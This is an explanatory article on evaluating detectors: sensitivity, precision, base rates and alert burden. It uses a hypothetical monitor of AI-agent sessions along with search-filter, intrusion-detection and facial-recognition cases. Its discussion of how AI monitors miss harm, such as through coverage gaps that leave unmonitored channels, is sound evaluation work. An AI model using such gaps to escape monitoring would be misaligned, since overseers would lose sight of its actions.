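# Reporting sensitivity, precision and false-positive burden in evaluations of classifiers and monitors

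## What do sensitivity, precision and alert burden measure?

A detector sorts items into those it flags and those it doesn't. Medical librarians use detectors called search filters, which are tested combinations of search terms that retrieve one type of study, such as clinical trials, from a database. Companies that run AI systems use misuse classifiers, which score conversations for signs that a user wants help with something dangerous, and monitors, which read an AI system's traffic, reasoning or actions and flag suspected harm. Diagnostic tests and tornado warnings are also detectors.

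A detector can miss a true case or raise an alert over something harmless. These errors usually affect different people. A missed case hurts whoever the harm reaches, while a false alert takes up a reviewer's time or interrupts a user who did nothing wrong. A single measure of a detector's performance nearly always leaves something out, so evaluators report several.

Most of the vocabulary comes from medicine. According to Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, Yerushalmy introduced the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" in 1947 as indexes of how well a diagnostic test works. Literature searchers later adopted the terms, and *Assessing the performance of methodological search filters* (Lefebvre, Glanville and Beale, 2017) treats a search filter as a diagnostic test for documents.

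In an invented example, an AI company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as writing and running code) handle 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor reads every session and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

### The two-by-two table

Cross the truth with the monitor's output and each session falls into one of four cells.

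| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 90 (true positives, TP) | 9,999 (false positives, FP) | 10,089 |
| **No alert** | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 989,901 (true negatives, TN) | 989,911 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Weather forecasters at NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, call the four cells hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. The columns depend on a reference standard, which is the set of labels the evaluator treats as true. Literature searchers call it a gold standard. All the other measures are calculated from the four counts.

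| Measure | Formula | In the example | Names in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% | recall, true-positive rate, detection rate, hit rate, probability of detection |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 989,901 / 999,900 = 99% | true-negative rate |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN), or 1 − specificity | 9,999 / 999,900 = 1% | false alarm rate, probability of false detection, fall-out |
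| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 10,089 = 0.89% | positive predictive value |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all items | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01% | prevalence |
| Alerts per true case | 1 / precision | about 112 | number needed to read, number needed to evaluate |
| Alert burden | TP + FP in a period, with the work or disruption they cause | 10,089 alerts a day | screening workload |

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are calculated down the columns. They measure how often the monitor alerts when a case is truly positive or truly negative. Precision is calculated along the top row and measures how often an alert is right. People often confuse the two directions, which can give very different results. *Papers that report diagnostic or screening tests* gives the example of a jury that convicts two of every three murderers who come before it, so its sensitivity is two-thirds. But a person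 it convicts has only a one in three chance of being a murderer, because the jury also convicts four of every seven innocent defendants.

A reviewer who sees an alert knows that the monitor fired, but not whether the session is harmful. Altman and Bland (1994) make the same point in *Diagnostic tests 1* about doctors, who have only the test result to go on. Their example is a liver scan that picked up 231 of 258 patients with abnormal pathology, a sensitivity of 90%, and correctly cleared 54 of 86 patients without it, a specificity of 63%. The scan flagged 263 patients in total, so its precision was 231 / 263, or 88%. The monitor has the same sensitivity and a far lower false-positive rate (1% against the scan's 37%), but its precision is only 0.89%. This is because the base rates differ. Three quarters of the scanned patients had abnormal pathology, while only one session in 10,000 is harmful.

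The number of alerts per true case is the reciprocal of precision, so it carries the same information. Lefebvre and colleagues think that readers may find it easier to understand than a percentage. It is also harder to misread when precision is low. A reader can mistake 0.89% for 89%, but the equivalent figure of 112 alerts per true case is hard to mistake for a good result.

Alert burden, unlike sensitivity and precision, is a count, so it depends on volume. The monitor with 0.89% precision would raise about ten alerts on a thousand sessions a day, which one person could read in a morning, but 10,089 on a million. The burden also depends on how long each alert takes to read. Gates, Elliott and colleagues (2021), in *LOCATE*, a small study of literature searching, ran automated searches for a year to keep a review of treatments for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants, up to date. The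 most thorough search returned 816 records and found four new trials, or 204 records per trial. Allowing half a minute for each title and abstract and five minutes for each full text, with two people reading everything, the team estimated the work at 17.1 hours. At half a minute per alert, one person would need about 84 hours to read the monitor's 10,089 daily alerts.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly, (TP + TN) / all items. The monitor's accuracy is 989,991 / 1,000,000, or 99.0%. If the monitor were switched off, its accuracy would rise to 99.99%, because it would raise no alerts and so classify all 999,900 harmless sessions correctly while missing all 100 harmful ones.

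Rewriting the formula shows why:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

With a base rate of 0.01%, sensitivity has a weight of one in 10,000 in the accuracy figure. Dropping sensitivity from 90% to zero lowers accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while removing 9,999 false alerts raises it by about a hundred times as much.

This is an old problem in document search. The Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, a textbook chapter, says that over 99.9% of the documents in a typical collection are irrelevant, so a system can look accurate by labelling every document irrelevant to every query. The problem can also arise when positives aren't rare. The University of York's *Interpretation of Diagnostic Tests* compares a test that finds four of five diseased patients and wrongly flags five healthy ones with a test that flags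 nobody. The first test makes six errors and the second makes five, so the test that flags nobody is more accurate, though it is useless. In the studies of search filters that Lefebvre and colleagues reviewed, accuracy was mostly close to specificity and did not indicate sensitivity, as the formula predicts.

### The threshold

Many detectors give each item a score and raise an alert when the score is at or above a chosen threshold. Each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and false-positive rate, and a ROC curve plots all the pairs. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also flags more harmless items. At the lowest threshold, the monitor flags all million sessions and has a sensitivity of 100%. A sensitivity figure on its own is therefore weak evidence of a good detector, because any detector can reach high sensitivity by flagging enough items.

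Search filters have no score, but their designers often publish several versions that play the same role. *An optimal search filter for retrieving systematic reviews and meta-analyses* tested four versions of a filter from Montori and colleagues (2005) on MEDLINE, the main medical database:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Records per relevant find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99.0% | 62.0% | 2,191 |
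| Balanced, leaning to sensitivity | 99.0% | 87.6% | 712 |
| Balanced, leaning to specificity | 87.9% | 98.5% | 95 |
| Specific | 81.6% | 99.3% | 49 |

The fourth version has about 17 percentage points less sensitivity than the second, but a searcher using it reads roughly a fourteenth as many records for each relevant one found. Which version is better depends on the searcher. The Stanford NLP Group contrasts web users, who want a first page full of relevant results and don't care what else exists, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who will read many irrelevant results to miss as little as possible.

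In the first two rows, both versions found 99.0% of the reviews, but the first required three times as much reading per find, so it was the worse filter on this test. Moving a given detector's threshold trades one error against the other, but switching to a better detector can reduce one without increasing the other.

### What counts as one item, and what the detector sees

The results of these formulas can depend heavily on the unit of analysis, which is whatever counts as one item. Suppose that the monitor's 1% false-positive rate applied to single messages, that each session held 20 messages, and that one flagged message were enough to flag the session. If the errors were independent, the monitor would flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of harmless sessions. That is about 182,000 sessions a day instead of 9,999. Errors within a session probably cluster, so the real figure would lie between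 1% and 18%, but readers can't interpret "a 1% false-positive rate" without knowing whether it refers to messages or sessions. Counting by session also raises sensitivity, because the monitor has several chances to catch a session that contains several harmful messages.

LOCATE contains a mild case of mismatched units. Gates and colleagues compared their monthly searches with one full search at the end of the year, but removed duplicates from the yearly search before screening and not from the monthly ones. The yearly search had 127 records per trial, based on its 505 unique records. Based on all 611 records, including duplicates, the figure would have been 153, closer to the best monthly search's 204.

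The definition of a true case matters just as much. Bikbov, Perico and Remuzzi (2018), in *A comparison of metrics and performance characteristics of different search strategies*, report that a single combined PubMed search on kidney disease returned 14 records for each potentially useful abstract, 65 for each article selected for full-text reading, and 77 for each article that finally yielded data. An AI developer must likewise decide whether an alert counts as true when a reviewer finds it suspicious or only when it leads to a banned account.

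Coverage is the share of traffic that the monitor sees. If the monitor read only 80% of sessions and the 100 harmful sessions were spread evenly, it would see 80 of them and flag 72. Its sensitivity on the sessions it reads would still be 90%, but the company would catch only 72% of all harmful sessions. An even spread is a generous assumption, because people who mean harm have a reason to look for unmonitored channels.

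The sensitivity of a literature search depends on whether the denominator includes studies missing from the database searched. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies* describes two definitions. The Cochrane Handbook, the standard manual for systematic reviews, divides by all relevant records in the database, while the paper divides by all the studies included in the finished review, from every source. Under the second definition, a search that finds every relevant record in MEDLINE still scores below 100% if some of the included studies are not in MEDLINE. In *Citation searching*, a case study of one review, the best single-database search found 30 of the 40 included studies. Readers cannot tell from this 75% sensitivity how many of the other ten studies the search missed and how many were not in the database.

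### Confused terms

Altman and Bland complained that sensitivity and specificity have "confusingly similar names". Their note can also confuse readers because it calls all 258 patients with abnormal pathology "true positives", while current usage applies the term only to the 231 whom the scan detected.

Some published errors are more serious. LOCATE's table of definitions has a row headed "Precision (specificity)", which treats two different measures as one. The formula in that row, relevant studies found divided by records retrieved, gives precision. Specificity requires a count of the irrelevant records that the search did not retrieve, which the formula omits. The same table defines sensitivity as records retrieved divided by eligible articles, which for the most thorough search would give 816 / 4, or 20,400%. Its formula for the proportion of studies missed gives the proportion found.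 The results that Gates and colleagues report in LOCATE are correct (100% sensitivity, none missed), but anyone who used these definitions in a new evaluation would miscalculate the measures. Specificity and precision can differ greatly. For one review in *Development and evaluation of a search filter to identify prognostic factor studies*, the filter had a specificity of 37% and a precision of 0.4%. The monitor has a specificity of 99% and a precision of 0.89%, so a manager who mistook the 99% for precision would expect one false alert in every hundred, when about ninety-nine would be false.

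Bikbov and colleagues also print their formula for the number of records per useful article upside down, though their results are correct. *Citation searching* gives one database a precision of 10.04% and 96 records per useful article. A precision of 10.04% would mean about 10 records per useful article, so the correct figure is probably 1.04%.

Weather forecasting uses two terms that are especially easy to confuse. The false alarm *rate* is the false-positive rate, while the false alarm *ratio* is the share of alerts that are false, or one minus precision. For the monitor, the rate is 1% and the ratio is 99.1%. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) reports that 10 of 26 surveyed articles in American Meteorological Society journals used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It also corrects earlier work by the same researchers, which used "rate" to mean "ratio".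 The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* includes a warning about this confusion, but its written definition of the false alarm rate divides false alarms by events observed. The formula next to it correctly divides by non-events. For the monitor, the written definition gives 9,999% and the formula gives 1%.

An AI developer that reports "a false alarm rate of 1%" could mean either quantity, and the two describe very different monitors. Printing the four counts beside the percentage shows which one the developer means.

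## Why are most alarms false when the thing sought is rare?

About 99% of the monitor's alerts are false because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to one. The 1% of harmless sessions it wrongly flags therefore far outnumber the 90% of harmful sessions it correctly flags.

### Calculating precision with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that converts the chance of an alert given harm into the chance of harm given an alert. Write p for the base rate, S for sensitivity and F for the false-positive rate. Out of all sessions, a share pS are harmful and trigger an alert, and a share (1 − p)F are harmless and trigger an alert. Precision is the harmful share divided by the total:

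precision = pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

For the monitor, this is 0.0001 × 0.9 / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or 0.89%, the same figure as in the two-by-two table.

The rule is easier to reason with when written as odds:

true alerts : false alerts = p / (1 − p) × S / F

Before the monitor reads a session, the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 9,999. The monitor is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful session as a harmless one (S / F = 90% / 1%), so an alert raises the odds of harm to about 1 to 111. The alert is strong evidence of harm, but harmful sessions are so rare that the flagged session is still probably harmless.

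The odds also show which improvements are worth most. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so a monitor that caught every harmful session would have a precision of 0.99% instead of 0.89%. The false-positive rate has much further to fall. With sensitivity held at 90%, precision rises as follows:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 112 |
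| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% | 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 2.1 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 1.1 |

These rows describe progressively better detectors, not the original monitor with higher thresholds. For rare events, about half of all alerts are true when the false-positive rate equals the base rate times sensitivity. For this monitor, that rate is 0.009%.

Now suppose the developer tests the original monitor on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless sessions. It flags 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, so its precision on the test is 900 / 910, or 98.9%. The same monitor has a precision of 0.89% on real traffic. The difference comes entirely from the developer's choice to make half the test set harmful. Any score that includes precision, such as F1, has the same problem.

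Sensitivity and the false-positive rate carry over from the test to real traffic if the test sessions of each kind resemble real ones. An evaluator can then take S and F from the test, estimate p separately, and calculate the precision to expect in use. But the test set must include enough harmless sessions to estimate F well. On 1,000 harmless sessions, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise one false alert on average, and one with a rate of 0.01% would usually raise none. An evaluator could hardly tell the two apart from this test, although the first has a precision of 8.3% in use and the second 47%.

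### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such probabilities intuitively, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

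The paper applies the same reasoning to intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. Its argument starts from four assumptions about a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users:

1. The computers produce 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day.
2. Intruders make two attempts a day, and each attempt affects ten records. The figure of ten comes from an earlier study of break-ins by Axelsson and colleagues.
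3. The detector judges the records in blocks of ten, called events. There are 100,000 events a day and two of them are intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000.
4. One security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms and will stop trusting the detector if about half of them are false.

With these numbers, a detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. At a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, precision would be 58%, close to the officer's limit. Axelsson therefore requires 70% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, or about one false alarm a day.

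The officer could investigate more than one false alarm a day, but a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson thinks an officer who found 98% of alarms to be false would soon ignore them all, even with enough time to check each one.

The officer learns little from the absence of an alarm, because almost all events are harmless anyway. In the running example, 99.99% of all sessions are harmless, and the share rises only to 99.999% among sessions that the monitor doesn't flag.

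The required false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 depends heavily on the assumptions, including a base rate that Axelsson calls subjective, though the formula itself is not in doubt. For rare events, the false-positive rate needed for a given precision is proportional to the base rate, so with 20 intrusions a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would give the same precision. In general, Axelsson advises comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not with the number of harmless events.

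The base rate also depends on the unit being classified. Suppose that the detector gave one verdict a day on each of 24 users, and that intruders had taken over two of the accounts. The base rate would be 8%, and a detector with 70% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 86%. But it may be harder to keep the false-positive rate to 1% over a whole day's activity than over ten records, and the verdict may come too late. Axelsson concedes that fixing the unit at ten records avoids the question of which unit to use.

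The officer's tolerance for false alarms is another guess. No one had run experiments on it in intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators would distrust an alarm well before half its warnings were false. If the officer would accept a precision of 2%, the requirement would be 100 times looser.

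Axelsson also assumes that every alarm goes straight to a person, but a second monitor could check the alarms first. If it had the same error rates as the first monitor and its errors were independent, it would reduce the 10,089 daily alarms in the running example to 81 true ones and 100 false ones. Precision would rise from 0.89% to 45%, while overall sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a harmless session that looks suspicious to one monitor will often look suspicious to another.

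Axelsson became less pessimistic about whether real detectors could meet the requirement. In the first version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that even detectors based on fixed rules could do so. The 2000 version compared the requirement with three published evaluations. Several systems, including all those that Axelsson classed as anomaly-based (they flag whatever is unusual), had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. At those rates, only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be true. But three other systems came close to the requirement, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency.

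The DARPA result may overstate how well the detectors perform. Axelsson suspected that the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless background traffic, so the test would not have shown how the detectors handled unfamiliar harmless behaviour. The 2000 paper concluded that proving detectors couldn't meet the standard would take as much work as proving they could.

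### Live facial recognition in London

In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a watchlist, mostly of people the police want to find. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex researchers observed the last six, and their results led to a dispute about how to count false alarms.

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, analysed 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 on sight and tried to stop the people in the other 26, but four disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that eight matches were correct and 14 were wrong.

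The system was therefore verifiably correct in eight of 42 matches, or 19%. Newspapers and broadcasters treated the other 81% as errors. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was "81 per cent inaccurate", and Davies (2019) reported a claim that 81% of the suspects it flagged were innocent. But 20 of the 42 people never had their identity checked, and Fussey and Murray warn against treating those matches as errors. The checks show only that between 33% and 81% of the matches were wrong. If the officers were right about the 16 matches they rejected, which Fussey and Murray call a reasonable assumption, the range narrows to between 71% and 81%. Most of the alerts were therefore probably false, but 81% is the highest possible error rate.

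The Met attacked the findings, according to Thompson. Fussey and Murray describe a wider argument over which denominator to use. In 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch had claimed that 98% of police matches nationally were false. Others who had evaluated the technology replied that false matches should be divided by the number of faces scanned, not the number of matches. This gives a far lower percentage, because the cameras scan thousands of faces an hour and seldom raise an alert. Evaluators of a trial in South Wales used a third method, counting a match as false if the operator rejected it. In London this would give 16 of 42, or 38%, but it would leave out the 14 people whom officers stopped and found to be the wrong person. Fussey and Murray declined to say which method was right.

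Dividing false matches by the number of faces scanned gives approximately the false-positive rate, because almost everyone who walks past is not on the watchlist. This rate is the chance that the system will mistakenly flag a passer-by. Dividing false matches by all matches gives one minus precision, which is the chance that a person flagged to an officer is the wrong one.

According to The Verge Today's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*, a facial recognition system deployed at Oxford Circus in early 2020 scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight matches, only one of them a person the police wanted. If the other seven were all mistakes, the system wrongly flagged 0.08% of the people it scanned, but 87.5% of its alerts were false.

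The Met's recent figures are much better by either measure. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. The press release omits the total number of alerts but reports that deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false. South West Londoner, a local news site, reports from deployment records that the false-alert rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Those percentages are too high to be shares of faces, so they must be shares of alerts. In 2026 the Met's commissioner, quoted in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gave a slightly higher count of 12 false alerts for the previous year.

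Two newer trials show how far the measures can diverge. The Met used fixed cameras from October 2025 to March 2026 in Croydon, south London, which it chose partly for its high crime rate. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests and one false alert. British Transport Police tried the technology at London railway stations from February to July 2026. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that it raised only one alert, which was false.

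| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | about 1% or less |
| Croydon, 2025–26 | 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | about 0.6% or less |
| Railway stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

*The shares of alerts for the Met and Croydon assume one correct alert per arrest.*

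Croydon and the railway stations had one false alert each from almost the same number of faces, so the false-positive rate was 0.0002% in both places and a passer-by was equally unlikely to be wrongly flagged. But nearly every alert in Croydon was correct, while the only alert at the stations was wrong. One alert is far too few to estimate precision from, but the contrast shows why we can't judge whether alerts are reliable from the false-positive rate alone.

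The two sides also disagree about what makes an alert correct. The Met counts an alert as correct if the person is on the watchlist, which includes people under court-imposed restrictions as well as people wanted for arrest. Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. In *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, a Straits Times reporter saw officers stop a man, question him briefly and let him go because the alert concerned court restrictions. That alert was correct by the Met's definition but false by one that requires an arrest warrant.

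Neither denominator shows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. The railway trial may have found nobody because no one on the list passed the cameras, or because the system missed those who did. To measure sensitivity, testers need people they know are on the list. The Met's early trials had a second watchlist of police officers and technical staff to monitor the system's performance. The Met and South Wales Police have also tested the technology with the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. Controlled tests like these can measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate, but precision in deployment still depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past the cameras.

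## How are literature search filters tested against a gold standard?

A systematic review tries to gather every study that bears on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combines their results. Missing studies can bias the combined result, and readers can't see what the reviewers failed to find. An irrelevant record wastes only the time it takes to read a title and abstract. Reviewers therefore want high sensitivity and accept low precision.

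Screening search results is slow and expensive. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) cites one team that took 189 days to screen 14,923 abstracts in duplicate, and an estimate that a single review can cost up to $141,194, nearly all of it for labour. Search filters reduce the number of records to screen. A searcher writes terms for the topic and joins them to the filter with AND, so the database returns only records that match both. A filter for randomised trials, for instance, might accept records that carry the database's own "randomized controlled trial" label or contain words such as "randomly".

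Adding a filter to a search can only remove records. The most sensitive choice is therefore to use no filter, as Moberg and Gornitzki (2025) point out in *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier*. A filter is worth using if it saves a lot of reading and removes very few relevant studies, but there is no agreed limit on "very few". Moberg and Gornitzki cite earlier studies that proposed a minimum sensitivity of 90% or 95%, while the developers of a machine classifier for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, aimed for 99%.

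### The steps of a test

Testers first need a gold standard, a set of records that they know to be relevant. Traditionally, people build one by hand-searching, which means reading every article in a chosen set of journals over a chosen period and labeling each one. Lefebvre and colleagues examined 23 studies that developed or revised filters. Twenty of the studies used a gold standard to build or check the filter, and in 17 of those the developers had hand-searched between 2 and 161 journals. The gold standards held between 58 and 1,587 records.

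Hand-searchers label the irrelevant articles as well as the relevant ones, so testers can fill in all four cells of the two-by-two table. But *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* (Sampson, Zhang and colleagues, 2006) cites a finding that hand-searching yields fewer studies per hour than any other common method. The chosen journals may also be unrepresentative, so a filter that does well on them may do worse on the rest of the database.

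The developers then choose search terms. The Hedges team at McMaster University, which carried out ten of the 23 studies, took candidate terms from the gold standard and from clinicians and librarians. They measured each term's sensitivity and specificity and used OR to join the terms that performed well, so a record needs to match only one of them.

Because developers choose search terms that fit the gold standard, the filter will probably do better on those records than on new ones. To allow for this, they can develop the filter on one part of the gold standard and validate it on the other. Testing a filter on records from the gold standard used to develop it is called internal validation. External validation uses a separate gold standard and better indicates how the filter will perform in real searches.

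The last step is to run the filter and count how many of the known records it retrieves. The team behind health-evidence.ca, a Canadian registry of public-health reviews, did this in *An optimal search filter for retrieving systematic reviews and meta-analyses*. In 2006 and 2007 the team had screened 136,427 titles to find 409 relevant reviews, and it wanted a filter that would cut the reading. It developed the filter on 53 reviews from 2001 and validated it on reviews from 2004 and 2005, of which MEDLINE held 207. The validation gave these counts:

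| | Relevant reviews | Other records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrieved** | 186 | 13,074 | 13,260 |
| **Not retrieved** | 21 | 1,161,536 | 1,161,557 |
| **Total** | 207 | 1,174,610 | 1,174,817 |

Sensitivity was 186 / 207, or 89.9%. This was slightly higher than the 86.8% on the development set, so there was no sign of overfitting to the 2001 records. Specificity was 98.9%. Precision was 186 / 13,260, or 1.4%, which gives a number needed to read (the searchers' term for alerts per true case) of about 71.

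These figures are very close to those of the monitor in the running example. The base rates are similar too, with about one relevant review in every 5,700 MEDLINE records. Yet the health-evidence.ca team considered its filter a success. The previous filter had found 191 of the 207 reviews but returned 46,622 records, or about 244 for each review found. The new filter found five fewer reviews but cut the reading by more than two-thirds, and the team estimated that it saved 384 hours of staff time at each quarterly update.

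The number needed to read is an average, so it doesn't show how many records a searcher must read to find the last few studies. One strategy from the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination at the University of York found 206 of the 207 reviews with a number needed to read of about 718, or roughly 148,000 records in total. A searcher using this strategy instead of the health-evidence.ca filter would read about 134,500 more records to find 20 more reviews, or some 6,700 for each additional review.

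Two features of the test affect how far its results apply elsewhere. The team counted only reviews of public-health interventions as relevant, so a systematic review of a surgical technique counted as a false positive. The filter's precision would be higher than 1.4% for someone who wanted systematic reviews on any subject. The gold standard was the team's own collection, built partly by searching with the previous filter. This gave the previous filter an advantage in the comparison, although the team had also hand-searched more than 40 journals a year and checked reference lists.

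### Relative recall

Sampson and colleagues proposed building the gold standard by pooling the studies that past reviews included. This takes less work because the reviewers have already searched widely and judged each study's relevance. The share of these studies that a filter retrieves is its relative recall.

Sampson and colleagues took 105 Cochrane reviews that had used the Highly Sensitive Search Strategy, Cochrane's filter for randomised trials. A librarian looked up each of the 2,014 trials included in the reviews and found 1,456 (72%) in MEDLINE. The researchers then tested three versions of the filter on those 1,456 trials: the full strategy, which has three groups of terms called phases; the first two phases alone; and a new, narrower version that left out some of the least precise terms.

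| Version | Trials retrieved | Relative recall | Reviews with no trial missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three phases | 1,422 | 98% | 86 of 105 |
| First two phases | 1,370 | 94% | 72 of 105 |
| Narrow version | 1,322 | 91% | 57 of 105 |

The ranking is expected, since the broader versions contain more terms. But results differed greatly between reviews, which the overall percentages don't show. The full strategy missed only 34 trials, and ten of them came from a single review, on herpes infections of the eye. The 98% average is therefore a poor guide to how well the strategy worked for that review.

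These percentages also cover only trials in MEDLINE. Adding the other 558 trials, which no MEDLINE filter could have found, to the denominator lowers the three figures to between 66% and 71%, a far larger change than the differences between the filters.

Sampson and colleagues conclude that about 100 known studies, drawn from several reviews, may be enough to test a filter. They calculate that if the true sensitivity is about 90%, a sample of that size gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 96%. The calculation treats each study as independent, but missed trials can cluster within a review, as they did in the one on herpes, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

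A more serious problem is that relative recall ignores any study that the reviewers themselves failed to find. If they searched with the filter under test, or one like it, the studies that the filter misses are also the ones most likely to be absent from the gold standard. Suppose the filter truly finds a share S of all relevant studies, and the reviewers' other methods find a share q of those that it misses. Then:

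relative recall = S / (S + (1 − S)q)

A filter's measured sensitivity rises as the other methods find fewer of the studies it missed. A filter with a true sensitivity of 80% would score 89% if the other methods found half of those studies, and 98% if they found only a tenth.

Sampson and colleagues' test was open to this bias because they selected reviews that had used the Highly Sensitive Search Strategy. Other search methods made up for some of the strategy's gaps. The reviewers had typically searched five databases and used two further techniques, such as checking reference lists, and 87% had searched a Cochrane register of trials. But the main register, CENTRAL, was compiled partly using Cochrane's MEDLINE filters, so it was a less independent check than it seems.

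Relative recall has an advantage over hand-searching because the included studies come from many more journals. Doust and colleagues, cited by Sampson and colleagues, accepted that relative recall may overstate sensitivity but preferred it to a gold standard drawn from a few highly selected journals.

### Thirty-eight filters for randomised trials

The largest of these tests avoided relative recall by using CENTRAL as the gold standard. Glanville, Kotas and colleagues (2020), in *Which are the most sensitive search filters to identify randomized controlled trials*, took the register's records from 2016 that were also in MEDLINE, 27,617 in all, and ran 38 filters against them. Sensitivity ranged from 2% to 99%. Four of the filters show the range of choices at the top of the table:

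| Filter | Sensitivity | Relative precision | Records per trial report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duggan and colleagues (1997) | 99% | 4% | 25 |
| Cochrane, most sensitive version | 96% | 14% | 7 |
| Cochrane, balanced version | 93% | 46% | 2 |
| Nwosu and colleagues (1998) | 86% | 96% | 1 |

"Relative precision" is the number of gold-standard records a filter retrieves divided by all the MEDLINE records it retrieves for the same year. It is called relative because it depends on how complete CENTRAL is. If a filter retrieves a trial that CENTRAL lacks, the trial counts as a false positive, so relative precision tends to understate true precision. The measure is still a reasonable way to compare the 38 filters, because they were all tested against the same gold standard for the same year.

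The number needed to read in a filter test, meaning the number of records read for each relevant one found, is a poor guide to how much a reviewer will have to read. In their test of 38 filters, Glanville and colleagues counted any report of a trial as relevant, whatever its subject, while a reviewer wants only the trials that fit one question. Moberg and Gornitzki reran the searches for three reviews by SBU, a Swedish agency that assesses health care and social services. With a later revision of Cochrane's most sensitive MEDLINE filter, the number needed to read was 77, 263 and 284, compared with about seven in the test by Glanville and colleagues.

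Glanville and colleagues also combined sensitivity and precision in an "f-score", which they define as a plain average. The usual F1 score is a harmonic mean, which is low when either measure is low. The filter from Duggan and colleagues has a sensitivity of 99% and a relative precision of 4%, so its plain average is 0.51, while its F1 score would be about 0.08.

The gold standard was again biased towards Cochrane's filters, because they had helped to fill CENTRAL, the register from which its records were drawn. Glanville and colleagues acknowledge this but think that records found in other ways, such as hand-searching, reduce the bias. These made up 5,619 of the 29,428 records (19%) they first drew from CENTRAL.

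The most sensitive Cochrane filter missed 1,098 gold-standard records. Running the filter again should normally retrieve any record it originally found, so most of the missed records must have come from the 5,619 that arrived by other routes. If all of them did, the filter retrieves only about 80% of that group. This is probably too low an estimate of the filter's true sensitivity, because the other routes supplied records that the filter hadn't already found, which are likely to be harder to retrieve. The reported 96% is probably too high, because it doesn't count trials missing from both MEDLINE filter searches and CENTRAL. The true sensitivity probably lies between the two.

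Of the 1,098 records the filter missed, 708 contained none of its terms, and another 230 contained only variants of them, such as "subgroup" where the filter had "groups". Ninety-nine were animal studies, which the filter excludes on purpose. The publication dates of the remaining 61 had changed in the database since 2016.

### Weak validation

Few filters have been tested against a gold standard this large. Harbour, Fraser and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting methodological search filter performance comparisons*, reviewed 18 studies that compared two or more filters. The gold standards in those studies held between 33 and 1,955 records, and none of the studies reported a calculation to justify the size. With 33 records and a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, which is wider than the gap between many competing filters.

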